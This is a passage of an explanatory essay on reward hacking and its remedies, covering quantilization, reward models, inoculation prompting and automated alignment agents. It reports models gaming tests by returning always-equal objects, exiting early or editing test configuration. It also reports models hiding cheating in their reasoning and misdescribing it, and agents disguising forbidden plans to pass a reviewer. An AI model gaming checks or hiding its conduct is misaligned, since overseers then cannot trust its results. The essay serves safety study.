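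A mild search helps a good deal because it removes the mediocre common answer, but a stricter one does harm. *Embedded Agency* objects that a developer who could see only the scores would not know when to stop, since adjusting *q* to make the search stricter seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. It adds that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers too.

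The bound limits good surprises as much as bad ones. If people would think of a brilliant plan one time in a million, a machine with *q* = 0.01 will choose it at most one time in 10,000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the expected loss of performance as significant and the method as unlikely to be worthwhile.

Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, and the machine quantilizes each separately with *q* = 0.1. The disaster could then become 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, times as likely. This matters for agents that take hundreds of actions in one task. Designers could quantilize whole plans instead, but would then need a trusted distribution of plans.

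*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilization in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a car between two hills earned reward for moving to the right, so a program that maximised the reward stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. In another, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, so it fell over. In the third, a pinball player could trap the ball between two bumpers, which Carey assumed the designer didn't want.

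The quantilizers learned from hundreds or thousands of human attempts and did better on the true reward than the maximisers in all three tasks. They did substantially better than plain imitation of the human players only in the hopping robot task with *q* = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two tasks. There is little reason to rank the actions if copying people works just as well.

Carey also worked out when the mathematical guarantee holds. The human demonstrations must be good enough on average in the ways the reward doesn't measure, and there must be a limit to how far the reward can *underestimate* an action. Only the pinball task clearly met the second condition, yet the quantilizers did best with the hopping robot, so the guarantee is a poor guide to where the method is useful.

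*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* prefers another way of limiting the search. In *myopic* training, developers don't update a model on results beyond a short time horizon, though an overseer's approval can stand in for those results. For example, a model that writes tests for a program and then the program itself may learn to write easy tests if it is trained on the final result. Training it on the overseer's approval of the tests removes that incentive. The paper reports that myopic training prevented multi-step reward hacking in experiments with language models, including one like this example. But it doesn't prevent single-step hacks, and the overseer must be able to recognise a good test.

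### Learning what people want from their judgements

Developers of language models already use reward models routinely. Typically, people pick the better of two answers, and the reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. In a common version, a one-point difference between two scores corresponds to a predicted chance of about 73% that a person will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Developers then use these scores to train the language model.

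Training a reward model on human judgments is the most widely used answer to step 2, and a good one for tasks that people can judge but not define. Nobody has to write down what makes an explanation clear, for example. Wiener wanted an expert to teach a translation machine for the same reason, but a reward model can score millions of answers without further help from the expert.

The reward model fails because it stands in for an expert but can only extrapolate from the judgements it was trained on, so it can miss something odd in a new translation that the expert could notice. Optimising too much against it therefore lowers the true quality of the answers, as happened in OpenAI's experiments.

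The human judgements can also be wrong, as with the simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the reward model's mistake. A second camera might have corrected it, but somebody would have had to suspect the problem first. Reward models are therefore less reliable for work that people find hard to check, which is where advanced machines are most useful.

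### Writing the intent down

Some developers also describe the behaviour they want in long public documents, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents can explain the reasons for a rule, so that a model can apply the rule to cases the writers didn't foresee. This makes them closer to the incomplete contracts that people manage to live with than to a reward.

However, training can reward what a written rule forbids. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models on coding tasks and told them about three ways to cheat. The instructions ranged from a request to cheat to a ban on cheating. The ban delayed and reduced cheating but didn't prevent it.

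The models' recorded reasoning often hid or disguised the cheating when the instructions opposed it. When questioned, one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, could still identify the methods as reward hacks, but it described its own use of them as *preventing* reward hacking. This fits the reworded version of step 3, in which knowing the designers' intent affects behaviour only as far as training allows.

A line in a prompt is much weaker than a constitution used throughout training, so these results don't show that constitutions fail. They do suggest that a developer can't rely on a published rule if training accidentally rewards breaking it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also read instructions that prohibited what they did.

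### Repairing tests and environments

The most direct remedy is to correct the specification once somebody finds a fault. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a common fault in training on coding tasks. The model must repair a bug in an existing project, and it earns a reward if the tests pass. But the bug is usually an old one that programmers have already fixed, so the model can look up the published solution and copy it. The developers can also reveal the solution by accident if they build the project with the correct repair in place and then remove it, because some of the leftover files may show what it was.

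Xiaomi's developers clean up the training environments, search them for loopholes before training, and audit the model's behaviour during training. They also add examples of good behaviour at an earlier stage, because they noticed a tendency towards reward hacking in early experiments. The audits matter most because, when the search misses a loophole, they can catch it before training has repeatedly rewarded the model for exploiting it.

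One remedy is ordinary debugging, which has worked well since the days of evolved programs. But people have to find each fault, and the repairs can have faults too, as OpenAI discovered with the replacement it recommended for a flawed coding benchmark. Debugging also works only where mistakes do little harm. Developers could have repaired ExploitGym, for example by giving credit for a correct report that a task was impossible, but OpenAI understood how much this mattered only after the attack.

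### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* is a way of limiting the damage when developers can't find every loophole and training will therefore reward some cheating. During training, the developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "use any trick that passes the tests". The model learns to cheat when it has this instruction. The developers remove the instruction before anyone uses the model, and hope that it no longer cheats.

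Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the method reduced reward hacking, flattery and toxic language, with little harm to the skills they wanted the model to learn. Instructions that readily produced the bad behaviour in the original model tended to work best. *Countdown-Code* reports an especially clear result with two small models, which exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time in training, when the prompt told them about it, and almost never afterwards, when the prompt did not mention it.

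The best-known use of inoculation prompting comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks also becomes worse in other ways. They gave models information about several cheats, either in a prompt or through training on invented documents, and then trained them on coding tasks from Anthropic's development work in which the cheats would succeed. When tested on unrelated questions and situations, the models that had learned to cheat also started to misbehave there. Inoculation prompting was one of the remedies the researchers tried.

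Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models at the UK's AI Security Institute. The three cheats were returning an object that compares as equal to everything, quitting the program before the tests could fail, and altering a file that controls how the tests run. In one version, the researchers first trained four models on about 70,000 invented documents that described these cheats. Two, Olmo-7B and Olmo-32B, learned to cheat in later training, while two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family did not.

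The wider misbehaviour appeared unevenly. Across all the tests, the two runs of Olmo-7B gave misaligned answers 12.8% and 10.0% of the time, and the two runs of Olmo-32B about 6%. Most of this came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which one run of Olmo-7B did 65% of the time. Golechha and colleagues also found that the invented documents made two of the four models more misaligned before they had any chance to cheat, whereas Anthropic had found no such effect. Some of the harm may therefore have come from reading about cheating rather than doing it.

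Their test of inoculation was less encouraging than Anthropic's. They trained Olmo-7B six times, with instructions ranging from "don't hack" to "please hack". The model learned to cheat every time, and soonest when they asked it to. But the most misbehaviour on the two most revealing tests came from runs with inoculation prompts, the opposite of what the method should produce. This is weak evidence against the method, because they did only one run per instruction, on a small model, with a training setting that they later suspected of reducing misbehaviour. But it does show that Anthropic's result may not carry over to every model.

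Inoculation also leaves the bad behaviour in the model. In another 2025 paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues trained models to write insecure code while instructing them to be malicious. The models seemed well behaved without the instruction, but telling them "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back. Even an instruction to write *secure* code brought some of it back.

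Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tried to close this gap. They invented a word for the bad behaviour, taught the model what it meant and used it as the inoculation prompt. They then deleted it from the model's vocabulary so that no user could prompt the model with it. The table shows how often Qwen3.6-27B cheated on programming problems by writing the expected answers directly into its code.

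| Training | Cheating when nobody asks for it | Cheating when a user types the English instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 96.3% | 96.1% |
| English instruction | 4.9% | 75.6% |
| Deleted word | 4.4% | 29.7% |

The original model cheated 31.5% of the time when a user asked it to, so deleting the word returned the cheating rate to roughly its original level. But the method failed on flattery and harassment. Africa and Holmes also gave an attacker full access to the models' weights, and the attacker recovered part of the bad advice hidden in two of three models. They conclude that their method hides the behaviour rather than removing it.

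These models learned from fixed examples of cheating. Wong and colleagues, cited by Africa and Holmes, found that the method gave only partial protection in reinforcement learning, where a model finds cheats for itself. A model that cheats all the time in training also gets no practice at the real task. Developers still use the method. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used it in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview. Backup seems the right role for it, since it limits what the model learns from a faulty reward but doesn't correct the reward.

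### Using machines to find the remedies

People find and repair faults slowly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of the work. They chose ten common failures, including reward hacking, deception and flattery, and a small open model that showed each one. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour and check its score.

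This gives the agents a specification to game, so Chen and colleagues took precautions. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents never saw the test questions. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero. Damaging the model's general ability disqualified a method. A separate copy of Claude read the code before each run and rejected any code that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. The researchers also kept one benchmark secret from the agents.

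The best-scoring method outperformed the original model on the secret benchmark for all ten failures. The methods the researchers picked for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all cases reduced the failure in longer conversations designed to provoke it. When the agents optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, as Goodhart's law would predict.

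Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas and gave each up to eight hours. On the seven failures the researchers worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the agents could test about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it scored. The result shows that agents can try many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour, but not that they have better ideas.

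In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had found about 2,400 training examples that raised the early model's score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score covers only the ten failures the agent was optimising against, so the two models may differ a good deal in other ways.

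A monitor confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or described a forbidden plan in a way that would get it past the reviewer. Only the resubmissions ever gained anything, and none of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating.

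### Whether the problem moves to the checker

A machine's ability to foresee what its designers do not can help them if they can get it to report gaps in a specification before anything exploits those gaps. Wiener similarly wanted machines to predict consequences and leave the decisions to people.

How far the argument reverses depends on what people have to check. If a machine reports a loophole in a test, a programmer can try it and see whether the test passes, even if he doesn't trust the machine and couldn't have found the loophole himself. But if the machine reports that there are no more loopholes, he can't confirm this by trying anything. He has to judge whether the search was thorough, because a poor search would produce the same report as a good one.

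The study by Chen and colleagues falls between these cases. People had already identified the ten failures and built benchmarks for them, so the agents were looking for remedies, not unknown faults. Chen and colleagues say that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Step 2 is about such failures, and the study provides almost no evidence on them.

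The checking was also partly circular, because Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, reviewed the code and confirmed the cases of cheating. If the model doesn't recognise some kind of cheating as wrong, it may miss it in both roles, so the true share may be higher than the 2.4% it caught. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on its score might tamper with the scoring itself.

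*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the danger would remain even if the agents were honest. Much alignment research involves vague questions with no benchmark, such as whether the evidence shows that a model is safe. The agents' answers could contain systematic errors that neither the agents nor the people reviewing them would notice, and the developers would then release a dangerous model believing they had fixed it. This repeats step 5, with the mistake now in the safety research. The paper argues that this risk exists but does not measure it.

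The speed at which remedies can be tested may also matter. Chen and colleagues could test a method in half an hour because the failures they studied showed up in short tests on small models. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, as with the group that attacked Hugging Face, so researchers would need many long runs to see whether a remedy had worked. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.
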